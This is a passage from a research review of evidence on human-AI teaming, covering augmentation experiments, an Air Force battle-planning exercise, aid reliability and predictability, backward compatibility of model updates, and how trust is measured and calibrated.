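This is good evidence of augmentation among professionals doing their own kind of work. But the AI users also had an hour's training in using it, so the gain comes from the tool and the training together. Adding AI to a pair of people brought no statistically significant improvement. None of the four conditions had GPT-4 working alone, so the experiment cannot test for synergy.

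In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly assigned 2,234 people to make advertisements with either another person or an agent built on GPT-4o. The agent could act more like a colleague, sending messages, rewriting the text and choosing or generating images in a shared workspace. People paired with an agent each made 50% more ads than people paired with another person. Their ads had better text but worse images, and were more alike. When Ju and Aral ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, those made with agents and those made by two people performed similarly overall.

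Even with 50% more ads per person, one person with an agent made fewer ads in total than two people working together. The experiment is useful to a manager deciding whether to pair someone with a human or an AI. It doesn't test augmentation or synergy, because no person or agent worked alone.

### What the Air Force's 97% compares

Missing comparisons are also a problem in military reports. In 2025 the US Air Force held DASH 3, its third Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Seven development teams, six of them from industry, worked with American, Canadian and British operators on tools that propose battle plans. According to DVIDS, the US military's news service, the best machine solutions were 97% viable and tactically valid, and the machines produced plans in under a minute. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable and valid.

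These figures compare machines (AI, 97%) with people (H, 48%), but there is no figure for operators working with the tools (HAI). If operators using a tool had chosen valid plans 85% of the time, that would be a large augmentation but still 12 points worse than the machine alone. The comparison also favours the machines, because it sets their best results against typical human ones. And the percentages do not distinguish slightly flawed plans from disastrous ones, which matters a great deal if the officer's job is to stop the disastrous ones.

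The exercise provides even weaker evidence about particular teaming qualities. DVIDS reports that trust in the AI grew, but supports this with participants' remarks, such as an officer's comment that seeing "80% solutions" had increased their trust.

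## Reliability and predictability of the machine

A machine's reliability is how often it is right. The Air Force's 97% figure for its best planning tools measures reliability, but an officer cannot use it to identify the bad plans. That depends on predictability, which is whether the user can foresee when the machine will be right or wrong.

Equally reliable machines can differ greatly in predictability. Suppose two programs check the same 100 drone photographs of a building for cracks, and each gets 90 right. The first program fails on the ten photographs taken in shade. An inspector who has noticed this can examine those ten by eye and accept the program's results for the rest. The second program's ten errors follow no pattern the inspector can see, so he or she must either examine all 100 photographs, which makes the program pointless, or tolerate the errors.

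### How reliable an aid has to be

The best-known estimate of the reliability below which an aid does more harm than good comes from a 2007 synthesis by the psychologists Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon. They studied diagnostic aids, which judge whether something is the case, such as whether two aircraft are on course to collide. According to *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), each study in the synthesis had to compare people using an imperfect aid with people using none, and the users had to have access to all the raw data and know that the aid made mistakes.

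Sixteen studies qualified and yielded 35 comparisons. Wickens and Dixon scored a comparison +1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened it, and 0 if there was no significant difference. A few comparisons scored +2 or −2. They fitted a straight line through the scores. The line crossed zero at a reliability of 70%, with a 95% interval from 63% to 77%.

This scoring ignores the size of each effect, so a large benefit in a small study may count as zero. Rein and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with Cohen's d. They kept nine of the 16 studies, dropping most of the others because they lacked a suitable comparison without the aid, and added three. The resulting 34 comparisons gave this line:

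d = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

The estimated benefit of an aid crosses zero at a reliability of 65%, with a 95% interval from 39% to 72%. This is close to the earlier estimate of 70%, but the two analyses share most of their studies, so their agreement is weaker support than it would be if they were independent. The threshold also depends heavily on two studies of simulated flight by one research group, the only ones of the 12 in which people did worse with the aid. Without those two, there would be no crossover point to estimate. The evidence that more reliable aids help more is considerably better than the evidence for any particular threshold.

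### Why one threshold cannot fit every task

Aids of similar reliability had very different effects in the studies that Rein and colleagues combined.

| Task and aid | Reliability | Effect on performance (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial visual search | 67% | +2.89 and +3.23 |
| Air traffic control, certified controllers | 67% | +0.07 |
| Simulated flight, aid that misses problems | 60% | −1.01 and +0.37 |
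| Simulated flight, aid that gives false alarms | 60% | −2.23 and −2.37 |

Automated aids that miss problems disrupt people's work differently from aids that raise false alarms, even when both are equally reliable. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) tracked where people looked while they flew simulated drones with one of two aids, both 60% reliable. One aid missed 80% of real problems, and the other raised an alarm in 80% of the cases where nothing was wrong. People using the aid that missed problems watched the ground less, presumably because they had to keep checking the system themselves. Those using the aid prone to false alarms were slower to look at the system when an alarm sounded.

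The person's own ability matters too, and simple arithmetic shows why. In a task with two possible answers, let p be the share of cases the person gets right alone and r the share the aid gets right. Suppose that the person switches to the aid's answer in a share s of their disagreements, with no idea which of them is right. Then:

change in accuracy = s × (r − p)

Switching to the aid's answer matters only when the person and the aid disagree, and in every disagreement exactly one of them is right. If a person who is right 65% of the time switches in 40% of disagreements, their accuracy will fall to 59% with an aid that is right half the time and rise to 79% with a perfect one. Someone who is right 90% of the time would do worse with an aid that is right 80% of the time. Rein and colleagues similarly worry that experienced air traffic controllers already perform so well that even an aid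 with 80% or 90% reliability might make them worse.

The formula assumes that people cannot tell good advice from bad. It also leaves out any benefit from having more attention for other work, which can make a mediocre aid worth following for someone with too much to do. In experiments for *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (2024), a doctoral dissertation by Patrik Schuler, participants had to detect targets while doing a tracking task, and they accepted some loss of detection accuracy to attend more to the tracking.

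The reliability figure also depends on what counts as a case. The FAA's Conflict Probe warns controllers of possible conflicts between aircraft up to 20 minutes ahead. Rein and colleagues used results from tests on recorded traffic from the Washington control centre, which engineers had altered to create conflicts. The best version was 96% reliable if every pair of aircraft that passed within 25 nautical miles and 4,000 feet of each other counted as a case. Most of those pairs were never in danger, and the program rightly gave no warning about them. When these easy cases were not counted, its reliability was 19%. The program is therefore well above both estimated thresholds by the first method and far below them by the second.

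### When reliability changes during the task

A machine's reliability can change during use, for instance when the weather turns or a sensor gets dirty. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, had online workers judge whether images of blue and orange squares were more blue or more orange. The split was 51 to 49, so the task was hard. Participants gave a first answer, saw the aid's recommendation and then gave a final answer, without learning whether they were right. Over six blocks of 50 images, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other.

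In Holland and colleagues' experiment, trust did not differ between the group whose aid improved and the group whose aid got worse, nor did it change significantly over the six blocks. Final accuracy still rose in the first group and fell in the second. In an earlier experiment by Rittenberg and colleagues, on which this one built, trust fell in both groups, while performance again rose and fell with the aid's reliability.

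Participants may not have noticed the change. By the formula above, even someone who switches in a constant 40% of disagreements will become more accurate as the aid improves. The direct evidence on behaviour is weaker. Holland and colleagues measured how often people switched to the aid's answer when they had a chance to. The trends in the two groups differed significantly, upward with the improving aid and downward with the worsening one, but neither trend was significant by itself. The analysis also covers only 80 of the 139 people recruited, because Holland and colleagues excluded anyone whose first answers were less than 56.7% correct.

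In a larger body of research, people do adjust to differences in reliability. In a meta-analysis, Schuler found that people more often followed alarms without checking them when a larger share of the alarms were genuine (regression coefficient 0.74). They also relied more on the absence of an alarm when it more often meant nothing was wrong (0.89). When the machine performed worse, they more often checked its advice against other information. Participants in Schuler's own experiments, unlike those in Holland's, could learn from the outcome of each trial.

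The production link for reliability is strong. Engineers can make machines more reliable and measure the result without participants, so the grading scale's requirement for trained operators does not apply. For example, changes to the Conflict Probe raised the share of its warnings that were valid from about 10% to 20% in the Washington tests. The performance link is conditional. More reliable aids generally help more, but the benefit depends on how well the person does the task alone, which errors the aid makes and what else the person has to do. Some of the studies used pilots or certified controllers.

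### Learning where a machine fails

Gagan Bansal and colleagues call the division between the cases a machine gets right and those it gets wrong its error boundary. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), they tested how easily people learn different error boundaries. Online workers played a game in which they judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI. Accepting right advice earned 4 cents and accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents. Players could also press a button that always gave the correct answer but earned nothing. Because the defects were random, players could not learn to spot them and could do well only by learning when the AI failed.

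Players earned more when a single rule, such as "red squares", described Marvin's errors than when they had to learn two, such as "red squares or small circles". They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, which gave them more possible rules to consider. Randomness in Marvin's errors was a bigger obstacle. If Marvin failed on only 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the rule, and never on other objects, players still learned to choose well. But if Marvin failed on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of the rest, only about half the players made the best choice, and they barely improved with practice.

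Bansal and colleagues conclude that equally accurate systems can produce different team results. Their experiment tests this cleanly but gives little evidence of how large the effect is elsewhere. A doctor can often judge a case without the machine, whereas a player's score in the experiment depended almost entirely on predicting the machine's errors. The samples were also small. Bansal and colleagues hired 25 workers per condition and removed the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude people who weren't trying. Some of those people may have been trying but failing to learn the rule behind the machine's errors, and the experiment was meant to measure how well people learned it.

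### How a better machine can make the team worse

When a developer updates a machine, what people have learned about its errors can become wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI to predict which patients will need to return to hospital. The AI is 95% accurate, and over a year the doctor learns that its advice on elderly patients is safe to follow. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, and the doctor keeps following its advice on them even though it is now least safe for that group.

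Suppose that in the assembly-line game Marvin is right about 80 of every 100 objects and fails on the 20 blue squares. A player who always accepts Marvin's advice breaks even, since 80 gains of 4 cents equal 20 losses of 16 cents. A player who has learned that Marvin fails on blue squares presses the button for those, accepts the rest and earns $3.20.

An update then raises Marvin's accuracy to 85%. If the remaining 15 errors are all on small blue squares, the player's old rule of using the button on blue squares is still safe, though slightly too cautious. If they are all on other objects, the player uses the button needlessly on blue squares, which Marvin now gets right, and accepts all 15 wrong answers.

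| Situation | Marvin's accuracy | Earnings per 100 objects |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 80% | $3.20 |
| Errors stay within the old rule, player keeps the old rule | 85% | $3.20 |
| Errors move outside the old rule, player keeps the old rule | 85% | $0.20 |
| Player has learned the new rule, wherever the errors are | 85% | $3.40 |

The share of objects of each kind is made up, but the payments and accuracies come from the actual experiment. Workers labelled 150 objects with a machine called Marvin, and for some of them an update after the first 75 raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Compared with workers who had no update, those whose update introduced no new kinds of error did better, while those whose update introduced new kinds did worse, even though their machine had become more accurate.

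The harm was partly temporary, because performance stabilised again as workers learned the new pattern. But the workers saw the result of every choice immediately. A doctor who finds out weeks later whether a patient had to return to hospital would need much longer to learn such a change.

Bansal and colleagues measure how far an update preserves what users can rely on with a compatibility score:

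compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version gets right

Compatibility is the share of cases the old version got right that the updated version also gets right, so a score of 1 means that the update introduced no new errors. Researchers trained two types of program for each of three tasks, predicting reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. All six updates improved predictive performance, but compatibility ranged from 0.76 down to 0.40, which means that the worst update failed on 60% of the cases the old version had got right.

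Developers can reduce this problem by changing what a program is trained to minimise. Ordinary training penalises all errors without regard to the previous version. Bansal and colleagues added an extra penalty for errors on cases that the old version got right:

new penalty = ordinary penalty + λ × penalty on cases the old version got right

A larger λ puts more weight on compatibility. As λ increased, compatibility at first improved with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility could noticeably reduce accuracy. Bansal and colleagues tested this method only on datasets, without human participants, so it is still unknown whether people work better with programs trained this way.

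### Language models

Marvin's errors followed a rule about shape, colour or size, but a language model answers questions on almost anything, so its users have no short list of features to watch. Its style can also mislead them. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that fluent wording and citations strongly influenced how people evaluated a model's answers and could hide factual errors.

GPT-4's explanations of its own answers did little to help people predict its behavior in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026). Twenty-eight people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Predicting whether an answer will be right is a different task, but a large rise in confidence with almost no rise in accuracy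 is a bad sign for both.

Another approach is to tell people in advance where a machine fails. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers show users how an AI performs on different subgroups of cases. Mozannar and colleagues (2023) tested a method that automatically finds patterns in a model's errors and teaches them to users. It improved people's accuracy at classifying images with an AI's help, but not at answering exam-style questions with help from GPT-3.5.

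Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, suspected that team accuracy was the wrong test, because a person may foresee that the model will fail on a question and still not know the answer. They taught the same patterns to 20 people and measured how well the participants could predict GPT-3.5's failures. Eighteen improved, and the average effect was large (d = 0.88).

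The result is encouraging but tentative. Participants saw the same 20 questions before and after the teaching, and the study had no untaught group to show how much they would have improved on a second attempt anyway. Most participants were doctoral students in language technology or their friends. Teaching also made some predictions much worse. On questions about moral scenarios, accuracy at predicting failures fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because participants applied the lessons to questions that the lessons did not fit.

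Both user studies tested models that are now old. Newer models make fewer errors, but the errors that remain may be harder to describe. Stringham and colleagues looked for types of school mathematics problem on which a model failed at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5 had five such types, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had only one, which accounted for 11.2%, so a user who had learned that pattern would still have no warning of almost nine in ten of its errors. This suggests that a machine can become less predictable as it becomes more reliable, though the comparison covers only two models and one set of problems and may not hold generally.

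Evidence is thin both on what makes a machine predictable and on whether predictability improves joint performance. Simple error patterns, careful updates and teaching users can all make a machine's failures easier to foresee, but the evidence comes from one artificial game, tests on data and a small study without a control group. The evidence that predictability improves joint performance comes mainly from the same game, and the teaching experiments by Mozannar and colleagues had mixed results. In July 2026, the conference paper *Navigating AI Errors* noted that little research had compared different patterns of AI error.

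### Whether reliability is a teaming quality at all

Reliability is largely a property of the machine, and engineers can measure it without a human teammate present. Its effect on joint performance, however, also depends on who uses the machine. An aid that is 80% reliable can help a novice but harm an expert.

A reliable machine does not guarantee a good team. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people worked with an aid that had a sensitivity (d′) of 3, equivalent to about 93% accuracy if both answers are equally common and the aid favours neither. The aid also displayed a confidence level. People made so little use of it that their results were close to those of the least efficient strategies the researchers modelled for combining two judgements. Pairs of people combined their judgements much more efficiently.

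Predictability is a teaming quality because it depends on the user as much as on the machine. A program that detects cracks in photographs but fails on shaded ones is predictable to an inspector who sees the photographs, but not to a manager who sees only its list of cracks. Reliability is better treated as a property of the machine that every teaming experiment has to control. If an experiment introduces a new display and a more accurate machine together, researchers cannot tell whether the display improved the results.

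## Trust

A reliable machine doesn't help people who refuse to use it. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) uses two military cases to show how widely trust in robots varies. In 2007 US forces took a combat robot called SWORD to Iraq, but soldiers never used it in the field because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly and they did not trust it to behave safely. At the other extreme, a bomb-disposal unit named its robot Sgt. Talon and gave it promotions and Purple Hearts.

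### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The usual definition of trust, from John Lee and Katrina See in 2004, is an attitude that a machine will help a person who is vulnerable in an uncertain situation. Someone who has nothing to lose, or who can check every result without effort, doesn't need to trust the machine.

Trust is what a person places in a machine, and the machine is trustworthy if it deserves that trust. Trust is calibrated when it matches the machine's trustworthiness. The soldiers' distrust of SWORD may have been well calibrated, because the malfunctions were real, and a campaign to win them over could have got someone hurt. Official guidelines often use "trustworthy" more broadly. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses it to mean lawful, ethical and robust.

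Reliance, unlike trust, is a behaviour. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and argue that researchers often confuse reliance with appropriate reliance, which depends on whether the advice was right in each case. Calibrated trust does not guarantee appropriate reliance, because a user may know how often a machine is wrong but not in which cases.

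### How researchers measure trust

Researchers usually ask people how much they trust a machine. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), dermatologists rated five statements, such as "I believe in the system", on a five-point scale. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024), participants rated their trust in the machine and their confidence in themselves, each from 0 to 10. Relative trust is the first rating minus the second. Someone who rates the machine 8 and themselves 9 trusts it a good deal but has little reason to defer to it.

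Questionnaires are easy to administer, but a single one cannot track changes in trust. Hancock and colleagues found that studies of robots almost always measured trust once, after an interaction. Li and colleagues describe attempts to estimate trust continuously from drivers' heart rate, skin conductance and eye movements. People might also look less at a machine they trust, but *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* describes the evidence on this as scarce.

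Other researchers watch what people do. In most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants answered alone, saw the machine's advice and then gave a final answer. Several measures come from this procedure.

| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | How often the final answer matches the advice | Whether the person would have given that answer anyway |
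| Switching | How often the person changes their first answer after seeing the advice | Whether the advice was right |
| Relative AI reliance | When the person was wrong and the machine right, how often the person switched to the right answer | How the person handles wrong advice |
| Relative self-reliance | When the person was right and the machine wrong, how often the person kept the right answer | How the person handles right advice |

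If answers are numbers, researchers can also calculate how far a person moves toward the advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If a doctor puts the chance of cancer at 70%, sees the machine's estimate of 83%, and revises to 75%, the doctor has moved 5 of the 13 points toward the machine's estimate. The weight of advice is therefore 5/13, or 0.38.

Li and colleagues count compliance and delegation as behavioural measures of trust, reasoning that people follow machines they trust. Behaviour tends to correlate with questionnaire ratings of trust, but only loosely. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), people rated their trust in an AI and chose whether to reject its help, check its work or delegate fully. Across 392 trials, the correlation between trust and intended delegation was 0.52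 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Yet in 79% of the trials with high trust, people checked the AI's work or rejected its help. People with low trust delegated fully only three times.

How closely people check a machine depends on more than how much they trust it. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) adjusted their oversight to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026), the participant least comfortable with delegating was a designer who did not know how to do the task and said, "I feel uncomfortable asking AI to do it. But I need to." An observer who counted only delegated work would have concluded that the designer trusted the agent.

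People also misjudge their own behaviour. Before the task, Ma's 20 participants rated how much control they usually kept when working with an agent on a five-level scale, and the researchers later used the same scale to rate recordings of each session. Seven of the 12 novices kept less control than they had reported, and none kept more. Part of the gap may come from the unfamiliar task, since participants had described their ordinary work. The gap is still a good reason not to predict people's behaviour from their answers about trust or delegation.

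### What makes people trust a machine

Several meta-analyses examine what produces trust. Hancock and colleagues (2011) found 29 studies of trust in robots, of which 10 supplied 69 correlations and 11 supplied 47 experimental effects. They grouped the influences on trust into those from the robot, the person and the surroundings.

| Influence on trust | Average correlation (r) | Average experimental effect (d) |
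|---|---|---|
| All influences | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| The robot's performance, such as its reliability | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| The robot's other attributes, such as personality and closeness | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| The surroundings, including team and task | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| The person's characteristics | 0.09 | −0.02 |

Performance had the strongest association with trust, but its experimental estimate comes from only two studies. The near-zero estimate for human characteristics also comes from two studies, so it reflects a shortage of research as much as a lack of influence.

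*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (Schaefer and colleagues, 2016) extended this analysis from robots to automation in general, using 164 comparisons from 30 studies and 63 correlations from 16. *Evolving Trust in Robots* (Hancock, Kessler and colleagues, 2021) updated the robot analysis and found significant influences from the person, the robot and the context. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues, 2023) drew on 65 articles about AI and reached the same broad result. Its many significant predictors included reliability and anthropomorphism, meaning how human the machine seems. Another meta-analysis, *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), found that trust was higher with explainable systems, though results varied widely between studies.

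Trust also varies with a person's disposition and experience. Hoff and Bashir (2014) reviewed 127 studies in *Trust in automation* and distinguished a person's general disposition to trust machines from trust that depends on the situation and trust learned through experience. In Küper's study, dermatologists who were inclined to trust technology reported more trust in the AI and followed it more, while those with more medical experience reported less trust and followed it less.

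Designers can make people trust a machine more without improving it. Kaplan and colleagues say that their findings will let designers raise or lower trust as needed, and that some of the influences on trust have no bearing on the AI's performance. Peter Hancock, a psychologist who co-authored all four of the meta-analyses on robots, automation and AI, warned in his 2021 talk to the National Academies, *Trust in AI*, that the model could increase trust "even in Malevolent Systems". He also described the rigorous research on trust in AI as "threadbare".

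There is extensive evidence that a machine's performance and other design choices affect people's trust in it, but this depends on people having some way to see how well the machine performs. In Holland's experiment with coloured squares, participants never learned whether they were right, and their trust did not follow large changes in the aid's reliability.

### Losing and regaining trust

Visible errors affect trust. In an experiment Lee and Neville Moray published in 1992, participants worked with an automated system that was 75% to 80% efficient. Their trust rose steadily with use, dropped when a fault occurred and soon recovered. Researchers have since replicated this result many times.

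Lee and Moray's participants regained trust by seeing the system work again. Trust repair usually refers to more deliberate efforts, such as a machine apologising, explaining what went wrong or promising to do better. Whether these are desirable depends on whether the fault has been fixed. If a technician has replaced a robot's one faulty sensor, soldiers who still distrust the robot lose a useful machine. But an apology that restores their trust before the sensor is fixed makes them less safe.

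The effect of trust repair on joint performance is untested by this report's grading scale. A test should measure trust and also record how often people accept right and wrong advice before the machine's error, after it, and after its apology. A successful repair would restore their acceptance of right advice without making them accept more wrong advice.

### The argument for building trust

The usual argument for building trust is that people use machines they trust, and that using them improves performance. The case of SWORD, a robot that stayed in storage, fits the first half of this argument. But most studies have looked at how trust arises. Hancock and colleagues (2011) excluded experiments that manipulated trust to measure its effects, and the meta-analysis by Kaplan and colleagues included only studies that treated trust as an outcome. These meta-analyses therefore cannot show that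 trust improves performance, however many studies they include.

The claim that trust leads to use has moderate support. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), people who trusted a conversational AI's competence were modestly more likely to follow it (standardised coefficient 0.21), while other dimensions of trust made no significant difference. In Küper's study, differences in trust accounted for about 6% of the variation in how far dermatologists moved toward the AI's advice.

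*Adjust for Trust* (2025) found stronger relationships when it grouped interactions by how much the user trusted the AI at the time. At higher levels of trust, people accepted wrong advice more often (correlations of 0.50 to 0.78) and rejected right advice less often (−0.74 to −0.90). These correlations compare averages for each level of trust, which smooths out differences between individuals, so they are weak evidence of how well one person's trust predicts that person's behaviour. But high trust went with accepting more advice, both right and wrong, so more use of an AI is not necessarily a benefit.

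### When using a machine improves performance

A made-up example shows how much depends on which advice people accept. A machine is right in 80 of 100 cases. A user who rejects its advice works the case out alone and is right half the time. Suppose the user accepts 90% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice:

- Of the 80 cases with right advice, the user accepts 72 and gets them right, then gets 4 of the other 8 right alone.
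- Of the 20 cases with wrong advice, the user accepts 12 and gets them wrong, then gets 4 of the other 8 right alone.

That makes 80 correct answers, exactly what the user would get by accepting everything.

| Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 80 |
| 100% | 100% | 80 |
| 95% | 30% | 85 |

More generally, let a be the share of right advice that the user accepts and b the share of wrong advice. Then:

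correct answers = 50 + 40a − 10b

Alone, the user would get 50 cases right. Accepting all the right advice adds 40, because the user would have missed half of those 80 cases, and accepting all the wrong advice subtracts 10. The user can therefore reach 90 by accepting all the right advice and none of the wrong.

More trust helps someone who uses this machine too little. A user who accepts half of all advice, right or wrong, gets 65 cases right, and one who accepts 70% gets 71. But accepting more advice without telling right from wrong can never raise the pair's score above the machine's 80, and it lowers the score if the machine is worse than the user. Getting better at telling right advice from wrong helps whether the machine is better or worse than the user.

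### Dermatologists who ignored good advice

Küper and colleagues' experiment with real experts can be analysed in the same way. They asked 223 dermatologists, with an average of 15 years' experience, to judge from 24 images whether skin lesions were benign or malignant. The doctors marked their answer on a slider, saw the AI's answer on the same scale and could then change their own. They knew the AI was about 80% accurate. The researchers had made it give wrong answers on five randomly chosen images.

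With the AI's advice, the doctors' accuracy rose only from about 64% to 65%, although the AI was right on 79% of the images. In 1,384 cases, the doctor's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, but doctors switched to the right answer in only 139 (10%). In 569 cases, the doctor was right and the AI wrong, and doctors kept the right answer in 487 (86%). Part of the low switching rate comes from the scoring, which counted answers near the middle of the slider as wrong. A doctor who moved from "probably benign" to "unsure" about a malignant lesion was still marked wrong.

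Dermatologists who trusted the AI more were more likely to switch to its answer when it was right, but less likely to keep their own right answer when it was wrong. Neither relationship was strong. Based on the test statistics, trust accounted for about 6% of the variation in switching to the AI's right answers and 4% of the variation in keeping their own.

More trust would probably still have helped these doctors a little, because the AI could have corrected them far more often than it could have misled them. If greater trust had raised correct switching by 10 percentage points and lowered correct self-reliance by 10 points, the doctors would have gained about 138 right answers and lost about 57, raising their accuracy by another 1.5 points. This calculation assumes that trust causes the behaviour, which the study cannot establish. The doctors rated their trust after using the AI, so those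 who had agreed with it may have reported more trust as a result.

### Face matching with a very accurate machine

Carragher and colleagues measured trust before people used the machine, which makes the order of events clearer. They showed 160 online participants pairs of photographs and asked whether each pair showed the same person. Participants judged 40 pairs alone and then 40 with the decisions of a simulated facial recognition system, which they knew was right 95% of the time.

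Participants' average accuracy rose from 82.2% alone to 91.3% with the system. Those who had said they trusted the system typically gained 10 percentage points, compared with 6.25 for the 30 who had said they did not. Improvement, measured as a share of what each person could still gain, correlated more strongly with relative trust (0.32) than with the trust rating alone (0.18). Participants' confidence in themselves did not correlate significantly with their accuracy without help, so it was a poor reason to override the system.

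Even the participants who trusted the system scored below its 95% on average. They could have matched its score by accepting every decision, but they overrode correct decisions or missed its errors. Most seem to have expected this, since 127 of the 160 predicted before the aided part that they would score below 95% with the system's help.

This is the best case for building trust, because the machine was far better than most of its users and nearly all its advice was worth taking. The case is unusual, and where a machine is only as good as its user, the same extra trust would bring little or no benefit. The result is also a correlation, so participants who trusted the system may have differed in other ways that made them use it better.

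### Confidence without better work

When a machine produces a long piece of work, users cannot simply accept or reject an answer. Ma and colleagues gave 20 professionals at a large technology company half an hour to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. All used the same coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The instructions pointed out that the data contained no record of who had left, so participants had to construct a substitute for it.

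The agent tended to make an error called label leakage when left to itself. It used certain facts about employees to invent a record of who had left, then used the same facts to "predict" that record. The resulting model looked extremely accurate but gave no information about real departures. Of the 15 participants who submitted a trained model, 11 submitted one with this error, and none of the 11 noticed it.

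Participants who trusted the agent more at the start were more confident in their results (a correlation of 0.68) and more satisfied with using AI (0.53). But trust did not correlate significantly with how complete or valid the work was. How people worked mattered more, as those who kept more control tended to finish less of the task (−0.59) but understand their results better (0.73).

Ma and colleagues describe their findings as hypotheses for larger studies to test. The sample is too small to rule out a real benefit from trust: they could score validity for only 17 participants, so a correlation had to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant. Participants with more expertise also tended to trust the agent more, so the effects of trust and expertise are hard to separate. The study does show that trust can make people feel better about work that contains a serious error.

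The evidence that trust improves performance is thin. The face-matching and dermatology results fit the idea that trust helps people who underuse a good machine, but both are correlational. Even if more studies of this kind suggested that trust increases use and that use improves average performance, the benefit would still depend on how designers build the trust. Making a machine more reliable improves its advice, while making it seem more human may only persuade people to accept more of its advice, including the errors.

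### Calibrated trust

Calibrated trust avoids part of this problem, because it falls when a machine deserves less trust. The dermatologists and the face-matching participants were told how accurate the machine was, which is the obvious way to calibrate trust, but they still rejected a lot of good advice. In the face-matching study, participants estimated the system's accuracy at 88% on average, close to the 95% they had read and well above the 64% they estimated for themselves. Their main difficulty was acting on their belief that the system was more accurate than they were.

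Knowing a machine's overall accuracy also has limited value, even for someone who acts on it perfectly. In the made-up example, a user who knows only that the machine is right 80% of the time can do no better than accept every answer and get 80 cases right. To get 85 or 90 right, the machine's errors must be predictable or the user must have enough expertise to check its answers.

Raees and Papangelis found mixed results from attempts to improve appropriate reliance. Seven of the studies they reviewed reported positive effects, five negative effects and six no clear effect. Second opinions helped, as did cognitive forcing, which makes people think about a case before they can accept the machine's answer. Difficult tasks and a poor first impression of the machine made reliance less appropriate. Each of these four findings comes from only one or two studies. The participants were laypeople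 in 20 of the 22 experiments, and about a third of the experiments used a simulated AI.

The evidence that calibrated trust can be produced is therefore thin, and so is the evidence that it improves performance. Appropriate reliance improves accuracy almost by definition, since anyone who accepts more right advice and less wrong advice will get more answers right. Experiments still need to test whether matching people's trust to a machine's ability makes them rely on it more appropriately. Ma and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which calibrating people's self-confidence improved team performance. This is promising, and it fits the finding that relative trust predicted improvement better than trust alone, but self-confidence is only half of that comparison.

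### Trust when there is no correct answer

All these measures of appropriate reliance require someone to know the right answer, and some decisions that armed forces might delegate don't have one. In October 2025, British and American scientists ran trials at two sites in England to find out when people would let someone else decide which casualties to treat first. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, a 2026 statement from Dstl, the UK's defence research laboratory, describes the design but gives no results.

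The researchers first used desktop and virtual-reality scenarios to establish each participant's priorities, such as whether to treat an injured victim before an injured attacker. An AI then imitated a lead medic whose priorities either matched the participant's or clashed with them. Participants reviewed the medic's decisions and said whether they would delegate to the medic. They learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI.

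Dstl suggests that greater confidence in delegating could let medics treat more people faster and so save lives. The trial tests only the first step, whether shared priorities make people more willing to delegate. It also reverses the Wizard of Oz method, in which a hidden person plays the machine. Participants believed they were judging a human medic, so even a clear result would not show whether they would delegate to something they knew was an AI.

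## Transparency and explanation

The dermatologists and the face-matching participants knew how accurate their machine was overall, but not which of its answers were wrong. Designers add transparency to give users that information while they work, so they can judge each action or piece of advice separately.

### Making a machine visible or unnoticeable

Some engineers use "transparent" in nearly the opposite sense, to describe a system the operator doesn't notice. For example, an operator who steers a distant robot over a fast connection, with good feedback and an immersive display, may feel as if no machine stood in between. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants*, call this seeing-through transparency and contrast it with seeing-into transparency, which makes a machine's workings visible.

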